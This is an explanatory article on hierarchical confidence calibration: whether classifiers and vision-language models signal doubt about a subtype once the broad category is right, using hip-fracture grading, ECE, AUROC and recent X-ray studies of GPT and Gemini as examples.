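# Do AI models know when they can name the category but not the subtype?

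## What does it mean to recognise the category but not the subtype?

Many AI models sort things into kinds. An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, while a vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Narrow kinds are usually nested inside broad ones, and a model can be right about the broad kind (the category) while only guessing at the narrow one (the subtype). A person who is guessing at the subtype tends to sound less sure. Whether a model's confidence also drops matters to anyone who has to act on its answer.

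A broken hip makes a good example, because surgeons sort these breaks in several steps. A hip fracture is a break near the top of the thighbone. If it lies inside the capsule that encloses the joint it is intracapsular, and if it lies below the capsule it is extracapsular. Extracapsular breaks divide again: intertrochanteric ones run through the region of two bony knobs, the greater and the lesser trochanter, and subtrochanteric ones sit just beneath the lesser trochanter. Intertrochanteric fractures then get one of three grades. Gan-Or, Ankol and colleagues (2026), in *Between Accessibility and Reliability*, used this scheme to test two general-purpose models on X-rays of 214 hip fractures that surgeons had confirmed at operation. Their cases fell out as follows:

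- hip fracture (214)
  - intracapsular (81): displaced (70) or nondisplaced (11)
  - extracapsular (133)
    - subtrochanteric (33)
    - intertrochanteric (100)
      - grade 31-A1 (34)
      - grade 31-A2 (37)
      - grade 31-A3 (29)

The grades come from the AO/OTA scheme, which the Orthopaedic Trauma Association and AO Foundation set out in their *Fracture and Dislocation Compendium* (2018). Its codes become more specific with each added character: 3 is the thighbone, 31 its upper end, 31A the trochanteric region, 31A2 a group within that region, and 31A2.3 a subgroup. Many papers still write these codes with a hyphen, which the 2018 edition dropped. An A1 fracture is simple. An A2 fracture has several fragments and a weak lateral wall, where the outer shell of bone measures 20.5 mm or less. An A3 fracture slants the opposite way.

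The boundaries between these categories are human conventions, and they have changed. According to *Management of Trochanteric Fractures*, the scheme based stability on the inner rear part of the bone until the 2018 revision, which switched to the lateral wall. The compendium also uses "intertrochanteric" only for A3, and it ends the upper thighbone at the lower edge of the lesser trochanter, so a subtrochanteric break falls outside 31A. The tree above follows the looser usage of Gan-Or and colleagues.

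The grade matters because it guides the choice of implant. *Intramedullary nailing versus sliding hip screw* (Zhang, Lützner and colleagues, 2026) reports that British guidance recommends a sliding screw for A1 and A2 and a nail inside the bone for A3, while American guidance accepts either for the stable A1 and recommends only the nail for the unstable grades. *Inter-departmental variation in surgical treatment of proximal femoral fractures* found that practice also varied by grade. Among 21,312 Swedish fractures, surgeons used a sliding device for 60% of A1 cases, 24% of A2 and 7% of A3.

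A model may name the category but not the subtype because it never learned the distinction or because the image doesn't show it. The AO Foundation warns in its surgical guide that emergency X-rays often leave the exact fracture pattern unclear and that a 3-D CT scan can reveal it. Doctors also have trouble with subtypes. *Femoral fracture classification in the Swedish Fracture Register* (2019), by Brandt Knutsson, Wennergren and colleagues, found that register entries matched an expert panel on 86% of thighbone fractures when classified to the level of 31A, but on only 68% when classified to the level of 31A2.

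### Label trees and why broad labels are safer

The hip scheme is a label tree. In the usual definition, given by Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024) in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, the labels at the ends of the tree, called leaves, exclude one another, every higher label is the union of the leaves beneath it, and each label except the topmost has exactly one parent. Each link means "is a kind of", and *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) uses the term coarsening for a move along a link towards the top. Coarsening a true label, such as calling a Labrador a dog, makes it less informative but never false.

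Every 31-A2 fracture is an intertrochanteric fracture, so "intertrochanteric" cannot be less likely than "31-A2". Goren and colleagues therefore compute the probability of a broad label by adding up the probabilities of its leaves, the most specific labels under it. Suppose a classifier gives one X-ray a probability of 0.30 for A1, 0.34 for A2, 0.28 for A3, 0.04 for subtrochanteric, 0.03 for the two intracapsular leaves together, and 0.01 for no hip fracture. The sums are 0.92 for intertrochanteric, 0.96 for extracapsular and 0.99 for hip fracture.

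The model recognises the category (0.92) but not the subtype (0.34). A2 has little more than a third of its category's probability, a share called the conditional subtype confidence. A blind guess among three grades would do about as well.

A model that states its confidence in words can give a subtype a higher probability than the category that contains it. For example, it can put 90% on "hip fracture" and 95% on "31-A2", a type of hip fracture, in the same reply. Those numbers can't both be right, but a reader who sees only the second can't detect the inconsistency.

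### Four sources of confidence

Confidence here means an estimate of the probability that a model's answer is right, either reported by the model or computed from its outputs. There are four common ways to get this estimate.

A classifier with a fixed list of labels normally ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The largest of these probabilities serves as the classifier's confidence.

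Language models don't choose from a fixed list of answers. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign each token a probability based on the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers would then always look doubtful, so researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens in the answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

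Correcting for answer length can hide a model's doubt about the subtype. Suppose an answer has six tokens. The first five, which spell out "intertrochanteric fracture" and the words around it, each have a probability of 0.99, and the last, which gives the grade, has a probability of 0.35. The product of the six probabilities is 0.33, but its sixth root, the length-corrected score, is 0.83 because the five easy tokens outweigh the one that carries the subtype.

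Token probabilities also depend on what comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The answers' average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether token or stated confidence was better calibrated. A claim that one kind of confidence is better than another therefore means little without details of how the researchers measured it.

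Agreement among repeated samples measures a model's confidence without access to its internals. It is the share of answers that match the most common one when the model is asked the same question several times. If a model names A2 in six of ten runs, its confidence by this measure is 0.6. Ten runs give only a coarse measure, in steps of 0.1.

The last kind is stated confidence, the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. Gan-Or and colleagues recorded this kind. Most users also rely on it, because a chat window shows the text and not the probabilities behind it. Stated confidence and token confidence can overlap. For example, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a method that stops just as the model is about to write its number and averages over the probabilities of the ten possible digits.

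Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared agreement between sampled answers with stated confidence in three models that reason at length before answering. They scored each signal by the chance that it gives a right answer a higher value than a wrong one. On science subjects outside mathematics, stated confidence from one sample scored 73.8%, agreement between two samples scored 66.6%, and an equal mix of the two signals, also from two samples, scored 80.2%. Of the 17 tasks, law had the lowest score for stated confidence from one sample, at 57.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

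### Calibration and telling right from wrong

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. If it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses this into one figure. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

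$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 26 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. The ECE depends somewhat on how the answers are grouped, and far more on the task. For models that read images, *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) reports token-based ECEs that are typically below 5 points on the ScienceQA question set, but one of almost 55 points for GPT-4o on another set, AI2D. Developers rarely publish the ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

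A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't show whether it knows the subtype. Suppose a model names the kind of hip fracture and the grade for each of 100 intertrochanteric fractures. It gets 95 of the kinds and 45 of the grades right, and gives every answer 70% confidence. Its ECE is zero, because 140 of its 200 answers, or 70%, are right. But its confidence is the same for kinds and grades, and doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence "discrimination" and argue that it deserves priority over calibration.

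Failure-detection AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. The model that gives every answer 70% confidence scores 0.5. A second model that gives the same 200 answers, but with 95% confidence on the kinds and 45% on the grades, also has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is about 0.80.

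Even the 0.80 overstates how well the second model recognises its own errors. It gives every grade 45% confidence, so the AUROC among the grades alone is 0.5 again. Its confidence reflects that grading is harder than naming the kind of fracture, but not which grades are wrong. Pooling easy and hard questions produces this effect.

AUROC, in turn, depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that is wildly overconfident but ranks its answers well gets a high score. Researchers who want one number that reflects both calibration and ranking use a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty that is lowest on average when the reported probability equals the true one. The best known is log loss, which is −ln *p* when an answer with confidence *p* is right and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is wrong. If a model's grades are right 40% of the time, its average log loss is 0.67 if it reports 0.4 and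 1.42 if it reports 0.9. The Brier score is another such rule, based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome. For the two models above, which ECE did not distinguish, log loss is 0.61 with the flat 70% confidence and 0.44 with the split confidence.

The penalty has two parts, which *CalArena* (2026) calls calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the loss that remains once the confidences are calibrated. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) credits this split, for the Brier score, to work by Sanders in 1963. Adjusting a finished model's confidences can remove calibration error but cannot reduce refinement error. For example, if a model gives the same 70% to good and bad grades, changing that 70% to another number will not help distinguish them.

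The standard adjustment is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant before the softmax. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, treat AUROC as unaffected by it, but Goren and colleagues cite evidence that it improves ranking. Kumaran and colleagues are right when there are only two labels. With more labels, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so it could improve the ranking.

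### A lower number, a broader answer, or no answer

For the earlier X-ray, with 0.92 on intertrochanteric and 0.34 on A2, a model could answer "31-A2, about 34% sure". It could also back off, which means giving a broader label because the narrower one is too uncertain. Here it would answer "intertrochanteric fracture" and leave out the grade. Or it could abstain, which means declining to answer.

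Abstaining discards the most information. Goren and colleagues imagine a brain scan for which a classifier assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant tumour types. A system that can only name a type or abstain will abstain under any threshold above 0.33, even though the probabilities for "malignant" add up to 99% and that is the finding the doctor needs most urgently. Backing off to the category preserves that finding. But a model can also back off too readily. If it answered "hip fracture" to all 214 of Gan-Or's X-rays, it would always be correct but would be no help to a surgeon, so any fair test of backing off has to reward specific answers as well as correct ones.

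How many right answers a model loses by abstaining depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71, a typical value for factual questions. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. They conclude that models should more often answer and express their doubt. That advice has a limit for fracture grades, because a surgeon who reads "A2, 34%" learns that the grade is uncertain but may not learn that the category is nearly certain, unless the model also gives its confidence in the category.

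An abstention is also weaker evidence about confidence than it looks, because it depends on the confidence threshold below which a model abstains. Kumaran and colleagues gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. Altering the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise its confidence made it abstain less, and lowering its confidence made it abstain more. But the models differed in how readily they abstained, and a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions and was excluded from the analysis. A model that always names a grade may therefore still have low confidence, with an even lower threshold for abstaining.

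Common scoring methods lower that threshold. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, drawing on earlier work by Kalai and colleagues, note that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. Surgeons, by contrast, can code a fracture as generally or as finely as they need under the compendium, which tells them to wait for complete information when in doubt. In the hip-fracture test, Gan-Or and colleagues counted any missing or uncertain answer as incorrect, so "intertrochanteric, grade unclear" scored the same on the grading task as a confident wrong grade.

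## How should confidence be measured once the category is right?

Suppose an aircraft classifier gives the Boeing 737-800 a probability of 0.4. Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *H2EDL*, point out that this number can arise in two ways. The model may put nearly all its probability on the 737 but split it among the variants, in which case it has recognised the category, or it may spread its probability over several manufacturers. A subtype's probability mixes doubt about the category with doubt about the subtype, so a fair test has to separate them.

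### Dividing out the category

An aircraft can only be a 737-800 if it is a 737. For any subtype inside a category, the rules of probability therefore give

$$P(\text{subtype}) = P(\text{category}) \times P(\text{subtype}\mid\text{category})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The last factor is the conditional subtype confidence, so one finds it by dividing the subtype's probability by the category's.

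If a model gives the 737-800 a probability of 0.4 and the 737 family as a whole 0.95, its conditional confidence in the 737-800 is 0.4 / 0.95, or 0.42. If the family has only 0.45, the conditional confidence is 0.4 / 0.45, or 0.89, so the model is highly confident of the variant provided the aircraft is a 737.

The same rule applies to a tree of any depth. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (Futami, Huang and Takeuchi, 2026) writes each leaf's probability as the product of the conditional probabilities on the path to it. For the X-ray in the previous section, the 0.34 on grade A2 is 0.99 (hip fracture) × 0.97 (extracapsular) × 0.96 (intertrochanteric) × 0.37 (A2), so nearly all of the doubt comes from the last step.

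A model is overconfident about subtypes if, among the cases where it gets the category right, its average conditional subtype confidence is higher than the share of cases where it also gets the subtype right. Many studies publish only averages over all cases. Dividing the average subtype confidence by the average category confidence then gives a rough estimate of the average conditional confidence, and the two are equal for a calibrated model.

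We first need to decide which category counts as the model's answer, because the likeliest subtype may not belong to the likeliest category. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) gives an example with two categories at 0.55 and 0.45, whose likeliest subtypes have conditional probabilities of 0.51 and 0.90. The likeliest subtype overall is in the less likely category, with a probability of 0.45 × 0.90, or about 0.41. The simplest rule is to use the category that contains the subtype the model names.

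AUROC should also be computed only on cases where the model got the category right, ranked by subtype confidence conditional on the category. Ranking by raw subtype confidence would mix in doubt about the category.

### Two models that look better than they are

A bird classifier names the genus and species in 1,000 photographs. It assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every genus and gets 950 right, and it assigns 0.80 to every species and gets 600 right. An aircraft classifier names the family and variant in another 1,000 pictures. It assigns a confidence of 0.80 to every family and gets 950 right. Its conditional confidence in the variant, assuming the family is right, is 0.90, but when it gets the family right, it gets the variant right only 76% of the time.

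| | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds: genus | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 points |
| Birds: species | 0.80 | 0.60 | 20 points |
| Birds: species, given the right genus | 0.84 | 0.63 | 21 points |
| Aircraft: family | 0.80 | 0.95 | −15 points |
| Aircraft: variant | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 points |
| Aircraft: variant, given the right family | 0.90 | 0.76 | 14 points |

For the birds, confidence in the species given the correct genus is 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, while accuracy is 600 / 950, or about 0.63. Pooling all 2,000 genus and species answers gives an average confidence of 0.875 and an accuracy of 0.775. That gap is only 10 points, half the gap for the species answers alone, because the genus answers are perfectly calibrated.

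The aircraft classifier's miscalibration is harder to detect because two errors cancel. Its confidence is too low for the family (0.80, against an accuracy of 0.95) and too high for the variant given the right family (0.90, against 0.76). Its overall confidence in the variant is therefore 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, and its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.76, also about 0.72, so it looks calibrated if only the final answers are checked.

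### Metrics that score each level

Futami and colleagues have published a metric, Hierarchical Utility Calibration (HUC), that stops such errors from cancelling out. It examines each fork in the tree, where one label divides into narrower ones. Utility is the value of the outcome to whoever uses the prediction, and the simplest choice is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. HUC uses the model's probabilities to calculate the expected utility before the fork and again once the true branch is known, then averages the difference over real cases.

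Suppose the aircraft classifier labels all 1,000 pictures "737-800". Its confidence in that label is 0.72 before the family is known, rises to 0.90 if the aircraft is a 737, and falls to zero if it isn't. Since 95% of the aircraft are 737s, the average confidence after the family fork is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, which is 0.135 above the original 0.72. At the variant fork, the label is right for 76% of the 737s, but the model's confidence was 0.90, so the difference across all pictures is 0.95 × (0.76 − 0.90) = −0.133. The two differences add up to 0.002, and a check of only the final answers would show just that sum. HUC reports the largest single difference, 0.135.

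HUC weights each fork by how many cases reach it, so it can hide a large gap in a rare category. If only 2% of the pictures show a category, a 50-point conditional gap inside it adds just 0.01 to HUC. HUC suits someone who wants to know where most of the damage occurs, but a rare category needs its own conditional figure.

Futami and colleagues applied HUC to 3,344 photographs of 30 species, scoring whether the named class, order, family, genus and species were right. The average HUC error across six kinds of classifier was 0.125. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.092, and a correction that adjusts one fork at a time reduced it to 0.034, while species accuracy fell by about 2.5 points. HUC error is the worst result across forks, ranks, ranges of confidence and groups of photographs, so these figures cannot be converted into a gap between genus and species.

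An older approach computes ECE separately at each level. Leathart, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks*, built a tree of two-way splits over 1,000 kinds of object and cut it off at increasing depths. The first split was well calibrated, but ECE rose roughly in proportion to depth, and the deeper answers were underconfident. Small errors at each split had built up as the probabilities were multiplied. Liu and Zhuang also report ECE by level, for aircraft and skin lesions. This kind of ECE still scores the whole path down to a level, so the aircraft classifier above would have an ECE of zero for its variants. Its miscalibration would show up only as the 15-point error at the family level.

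Log loss separates the levels without any sorting into groups. It is −ln of the probability given to the true label. A leaf's probability is the product of the probabilities at each fork, so its loss is the sum of the losses at those forks, as Leathart and colleagues prove. If the X-ray's true grade is A2, the total loss is −ln 0.34 = 1.08, of which 0.08 comes from the steps down to "intertrochanteric" and 1.00 from the grade. A high loss at the grade doesn't necessarily mean the model is overconfident, because the image may not show the grade.

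### Why raw subtype confidence favours the model

Some studies record confidence in the subtype but not in the category, so the subtype confidence can't be divided by the category confidence. Comparing the raw subtype confidence with accuracy among the category-correct cases instead biases the result in the model's favour.

A perfectly calibrated classifier that gives every category 0.80 and every subtype 0.60 gets 800 categories and 600 subtypes right out of 1,000 cases. Among the 800, its subtype accuracy is 600 / 800 = 75%, so its 60% confidence looks 15 points too low even though it is calibrated across all 1,000 cases. This happens because the 60% allows for the possibility of a wrong category, and counting only the 800 removes every case in which the category was wrong.

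In general, among cases where a calibrated model gets the category right, its accuracy on the subtype equals the subtype's probability divided by the category's. This ratio, the conditional confidence, is never lower than the raw confidence, and it is higher whenever the category's probability is below 1. So if raw confidence exceeds accuracy among these cases, conditional confidence exceeds it by at least as much, and the model is overconfident. For the bird classifier, raw confidence exceeds accuracy by 17 points, and conditional confidence exceeds it by 21.

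A result that shows no overconfidence proves much less than one that does. The aircraft classifier's raw confidence of 0.72 is below its conditional accuracy of 0.76, so it seems slightly underconfident, but it is overconfident about variants by 14 points.

The opposite mismatch is to compare conditional confidence with subtype accuracy over all cases. The perfectly calibrated classifier then seems overconfident by 15 points, because its confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 60%. Confidence and accuracy have to be measured on the same set of cases.

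### When subtype probabilities can be added up

Calculating conditional confidence requires a category probability, which for a classifier with a fixed list of labels is usually the sum of the probabilities of the category's subtypes. Whether that sum is reliable depends on how the classifier is calibrated. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) distinguishes confidence calibration, which checks only the highest probability in each prediction, from classwise calibration, which checks each label's probability separately.

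The probability of a category is the sum of the probabilities of its subtypes, so checking only the highest one is not enough. Davis (2022), in *Confident AI*, imagines a vehicle classifier that gives "Toyota sedan" a probability of 61%. Adding the other sedans brings "sedan" to 84%, and adding the other body styles brings "car" to 98%. The 61% may be reliable, but the other 37 points come from probabilities that this check leaves out. Davis therefore requires "total" calibration, in which all of the output probabilities are calibrated, but says this is difficult to achieve.

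Even that condition needs a strict reading. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) note in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that a model's probabilities for "cat" and for "dog" can each be calibrated while their sum is a badly calibrated probability for "cat or dog". For example, suppose a simplified hip fracture scheme has two intertrochanteric grades, A1 and A2, and there are two equally large groups of X-rays. The model gives every X-ray within a group the same prediction.

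| | A1 | A2 | Subtrochanteric | Intracapsular | Intertrochanteric (A1 + A2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, predicted | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Group 1, true share | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Group 2, predicted | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Group 2, true share | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Every label passes the classwise check. For example, the model gives every X-ray a 0.3 probability of being A1, and 30% of the X-rays across the groups are A1. Yet the summed probability for "intertrochanteric" is 30 percentage points too low in group 1 and 30 points too high in group 2.

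Adding the subtype probabilities gives the right probability for the category if the whole list of probabilities is calibrated. This means that among all the cases that receive exactly the same list, each label occurs as often as its listed probability. Because the labels exclude one another, their true shares add up just as their probabilities do, so the category's share equals the sum. Dividing a subtype's share by the category's share then gives the right conditional probability. Futami and colleagues prove this and the converse, that if the conditional probabilities at every fork are right for every list, the whole list is calibrated.

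Gopalan and colleagues show that the number of cases needed to verify full calibration grows exponentially with the number of labels, so it can't be done in general for a large set. They propose a weaker standard, which requires the summed probability of any group of labels to be close to calibrated. For a fixed tolerance, the work of checking this grows only polynomially with the number of labels. If the labels are already organized into a single tree of categories and subtypes, a simpler check is to treat each category as a yes-or-no question and compare the summed probability of its subtypes with how often the category is right.

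A model can pass this check at both levels and still have the wrong confidence in individual cases. Futami and colleagues construct a model that gives a category 0.50 and one of its subtypes 0.25 in every case. Both numbers are right on average, and so is the conditional confidence of 0.50. But the subtype makes up 75% of its category in one half of the data and 25% in the other, so the conditional confidence is always off by 25 percentage points. The error appears only when the data is split in a way that separates these halves. For the species photographs, they also scored groups split by brightness, contrast and shape.

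### Confidences that don't add up

A language model's confidences in separate options often don't sum to one, as probabilities from one softmax do. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports total confidence over the four options of a multiple-choice question, only one of which can be right. Averaged over models, the total ranged from roughly 198% to 315% when the model had supplied the answer, and from 135% to 243% when the user had. Adding such numbers over the grades of a fracture could give the category a probability of 2 or 3. Dividing the subtype's confidence by the category's can also give an impossible result, since the earlier pair of 90% for "hip fracture" and 95% for "31-A2" gives a conditional confidence of 106%.

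One could ask for the conditional confidence directly by telling the model to assume the category and then asking for the subtype. Joy tested whether these answers are consistent with each other in two systems, Jev and Laya, which return a probability for every option. For each of 2,500 short texts, Joy asked for the broad category, the specific label among all labels, and the specific label assuming each category in turn.

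The broad and specific answers disagreed widely. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, about 35% of Jev's probability and 59% of Laya's would have had to move between categories for the broad answers to match the sums of the specific ones. For example, given a request to pay an electricity bill, Jev put all its probability on the label "pay bill". When asked for the category, it gave the highest probability to "utility" and none to "banking", where the dataset puts bill payments. Multiplying the category and label probabilities therefore gave the correct label a probability of zero.

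Joy cautions that the conditional question changes the instructions and the options as well as the assumed category, so the disagreement need not reveal anything about a model's internal beliefs. It does mean that a ratio of two stated confidences and a directly requested conditional confidence are different quantities, so a study has to report which one it used. The conditional question also tells the model the category, so a study still has to check separately whether the model would have found the category itself.

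### Which cases enter the test

Keeping only the cases where a model got the category right tends to leave a larger share of clear images, because models recognise the category more often in clear images than in poor ones. This does no harm when assessing a single, fully calibrated model, since the conditional confidence already assumes that the category is right, but it can distort comparisons between models. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compares two models on 219 images of diatoms, a kind of single-celled alga. Each got 152 species right. The model trained on the whole taxonomy placed 214 images in the right genus, and the model trained on species alone placed 197. Species accuracy given the right genus is therefore 71% for the first model and 77% for the second. The model that is better at genus looks worse at species because its accuracy is calculated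 over 17 more images, with no more correct species. A fairer comparison would use only the images whose genus both models got right.

Small samples also bias ECE upward. *Between Accessibility and Reliability*, the hip-fracture test, had only 29 A3 fractures. If a perfectly calibrated model graded them with confidences near 70%, and the answers were sorted into five groups of about six, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 15 points between confidence and accuracy. Because ECE takes the absolute value of each group's gap, chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) shows in simulations that this bias is worse for better-calibrated models, which makes improvements in calibration hard to measure.

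With so few cases, it is better to compare a single average confidence with a single accuracy and give the margin of error. Even then, an accuracy of 76% measured on 29 cases is uncertain by about 16 points either way, so a conditional gap of 14 points could be chance. With 950 cases, the margin is under 3 points. Futami and colleagues prove a bound under which being 95% sure of an HUC score to within 0.05 would take about 184,000 cases for a tree with two forks. The bound covers the worst case, and real errors are probably much smaller. A study that uses ECE can at least vary the number of groups, as Joy did with 10, 15 and 20.

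The last mistake is to count a missed category as a subtype error. If a model calls a fractured hip normal, it also gets the grade wrong, but that doesn't show whether it can grade fractures. Such cases can make up most of the errors. Liu and Zhuang found that their skin-lesion classifiers got about 57% of the finest labels right, and about 79% when given the correct one of four broad classes. Choosing the wrong broad class accounted for 70–74% of all wrong fine labels.

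Joy's figures show how much the balance between category errors and subtype errors can vary. When Jev first chose a category and then a label inside it, it made 354 errors on 1,000 CLINC150 requests, and 317 of them were wrong categories. Within the right category, it was correct 94.6% of the time. Laya's errors on TREC, a set of 500 factual questions sorted by the type of answer they call for, were mostly within the right category. It chose the wrong category only 54 times, but was correct on just 37.4% of the rest. Laya on TREC is therefore much closer to a model that can name the category but not the subtype, a difference that can't be seen from accuracy on the finest labels alone.

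The solution is to record separately whether the answer is right at each level. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (2026) does this for language models that classify organisms. It also computes a partial-credit score from the labels that the predicted and true paths share, but uses it only as an extra training target. Partial credit would be a poor way to judge confidence in the subtype. On the hip tree, a model that answers A2 for an A3 fracture shares three of four labels with the truth and would earn 0.75, even though it has the subtype wrong.

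## Do models that read X-rays know when they cannot tell the type?

Chatbots that read X-rays often find a hip fracture or a bone tumour but name the wrong type. Two studies from 2026, one on hip fractures and one on bone tumours, recorded the chatbots' self-reported confidence. Neither study collected separate ratings for the category and the subtype, so neither directly measured confidence in the subtype given the category. The tumour study comes closer because its ratings were for confidence in the diagnosis itself.

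### Finding a hip fracture and grading it

Gan-Or and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on each of their 214 X-rays with six different prompts, starting a new session every time. Four prompts told the model that the hip was broken and asked for a classification. One of these added nothing else, one gave the correct side, one gave the correct side and the full clinical context, and one deliberately gave the wrong side. The remaining two prompts, one with the correct side and one without, left the model to decide whether there was a fracture at all. With no cue of any kind, the models got these answers right:

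| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a hip fracture | 188 of 214 (87.9%) | 202 of 214 (94.4%) |
| Broad pattern: intracapsular or extracapsular | 152 of 214 (71.0%) | 157 of 214 (73.4%) |
| Intracapsular: displaced or not | 31 of 81 (38.3%) | 27 of 81 (33.3%) |
| Extracapsular: recognise a subtrochanteric fracture | 7 of 33 (21.2%) | 15 of 33 (45.5%) |
| Intertrochanteric: AO/OTA grade | 23 of 100 (23.0%) | 40 of 100 (40.0%) |

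These grade results are poor, since calling all 100 intertrochanteric fractures A2 would have got 37 right. Adding the correct side to the prompt didn't help. GPT again graded 23 correctly and Gemini 37.

Missed fractures explain only some of the wrong grades. When a model saw no fracture, the study marked all its later answers wrong. GPT missed 26 fractures, but even if all 26 were intertrochanteric, it graded only 23 of the other 74 correctly, or 31%. Gemini missed 12, and the same calculation gives at most 40 of 88, or 45%.

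It is harder to say how well the models grade once they have the broad pattern right. A model that mistakes an intertrochanteric fracture for an intracapsular one has no grade to give, and the study counted that as a wrong grade. Including missed fractures, GPT got the broad pattern wrong in 62 cases and Gemini in 57, but the paper doesn't break these down by the true type of fracture. If all of them were intertrochanteric, GPT graded 23 of the remaining 38 correctly (61%) and Gemini 40 of 43 (93%). That extreme is unlikely, but it shows that the 23% and 40% don't measure how often the models grade correctly when they have the broad pattern right.

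The prompts stating that there was a fracture give a cleaner test, because the model could no longer miss the fracture. With these prompts, GPT judged displacement correctly in 59% of intracapsular fractures, and in 74% when given the full clinical context. Gemini was correct in 41–46%. But answering "displaced" every time would have scored 86%, because 70 of the 81 fractures were displaced.

When the prompt gave the wrong side instead of the correct one, GPT's accuracy in naming the side fell from 91% to 66%, and Gemini's fell from 98% to 57%. A confident answer from these models may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the X-ray.

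The two models also agreed on displacement and grade barely more often than expected by chance. Surgeons themselves reach only fair agreement on AO/OTA grades, but a dedicated classifier can do much better. Gan-Or and colleagues cite one by Marullo and colleagues (2024) that classified 31A and 31B fractures with about 90% accuracy.

### Confidence that barely reacts to errors

GPT's median stated confidence was 93 when it got the broad pattern right and 91 when it got the pattern wrong. Gemini's was 95 in both cases. A doctor who saw only the confidence scores could not have told which answers to distrust, although more than a quarter of the patterns were wrong in the runs without a fracture cue.

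This comparison concerns the broad pattern, not the grade. It shows that a model's stated confidence hardly drops when it gets the category wrong, which is a more basic failure than not noticing doubt about the subtype. Stated confidence probably doesn't drop much more when the grade is wrong, but the published figures don't test that.

A smaller experiment suggests that the two models' confidences fail for different reasons. Gan-Or and colleagues ran 25 of the X-rays five times through each model, with no cue, and calculated an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in confidence that comes from differences between X-rays rather than between repeated runs. It was 0.92 for GPT, so GPT gave each image much the same confidence every time. Its confidence reflects something stable about the image, but apparently not whether the answer is right. Gemini's correlation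 was only 0.15, so most of the variation in its confidence was noise, even though its confidence averaged 97. The researchers note that different sampling settings may explain some of this contrast.

Older models were no better at the simpler task of detecting a fracture. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports a test on children's wrist X-rays in which models had to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 90 for 99.4% of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 79.0 when right and 79.2 when wrong, and GPT-4o was more confident when wrong (65.4) than when right (56.1). A score for how likely a fracture was, calculated from each answer and its confidence, separated broken wrists from unbroken ones no better than chance (AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.52).

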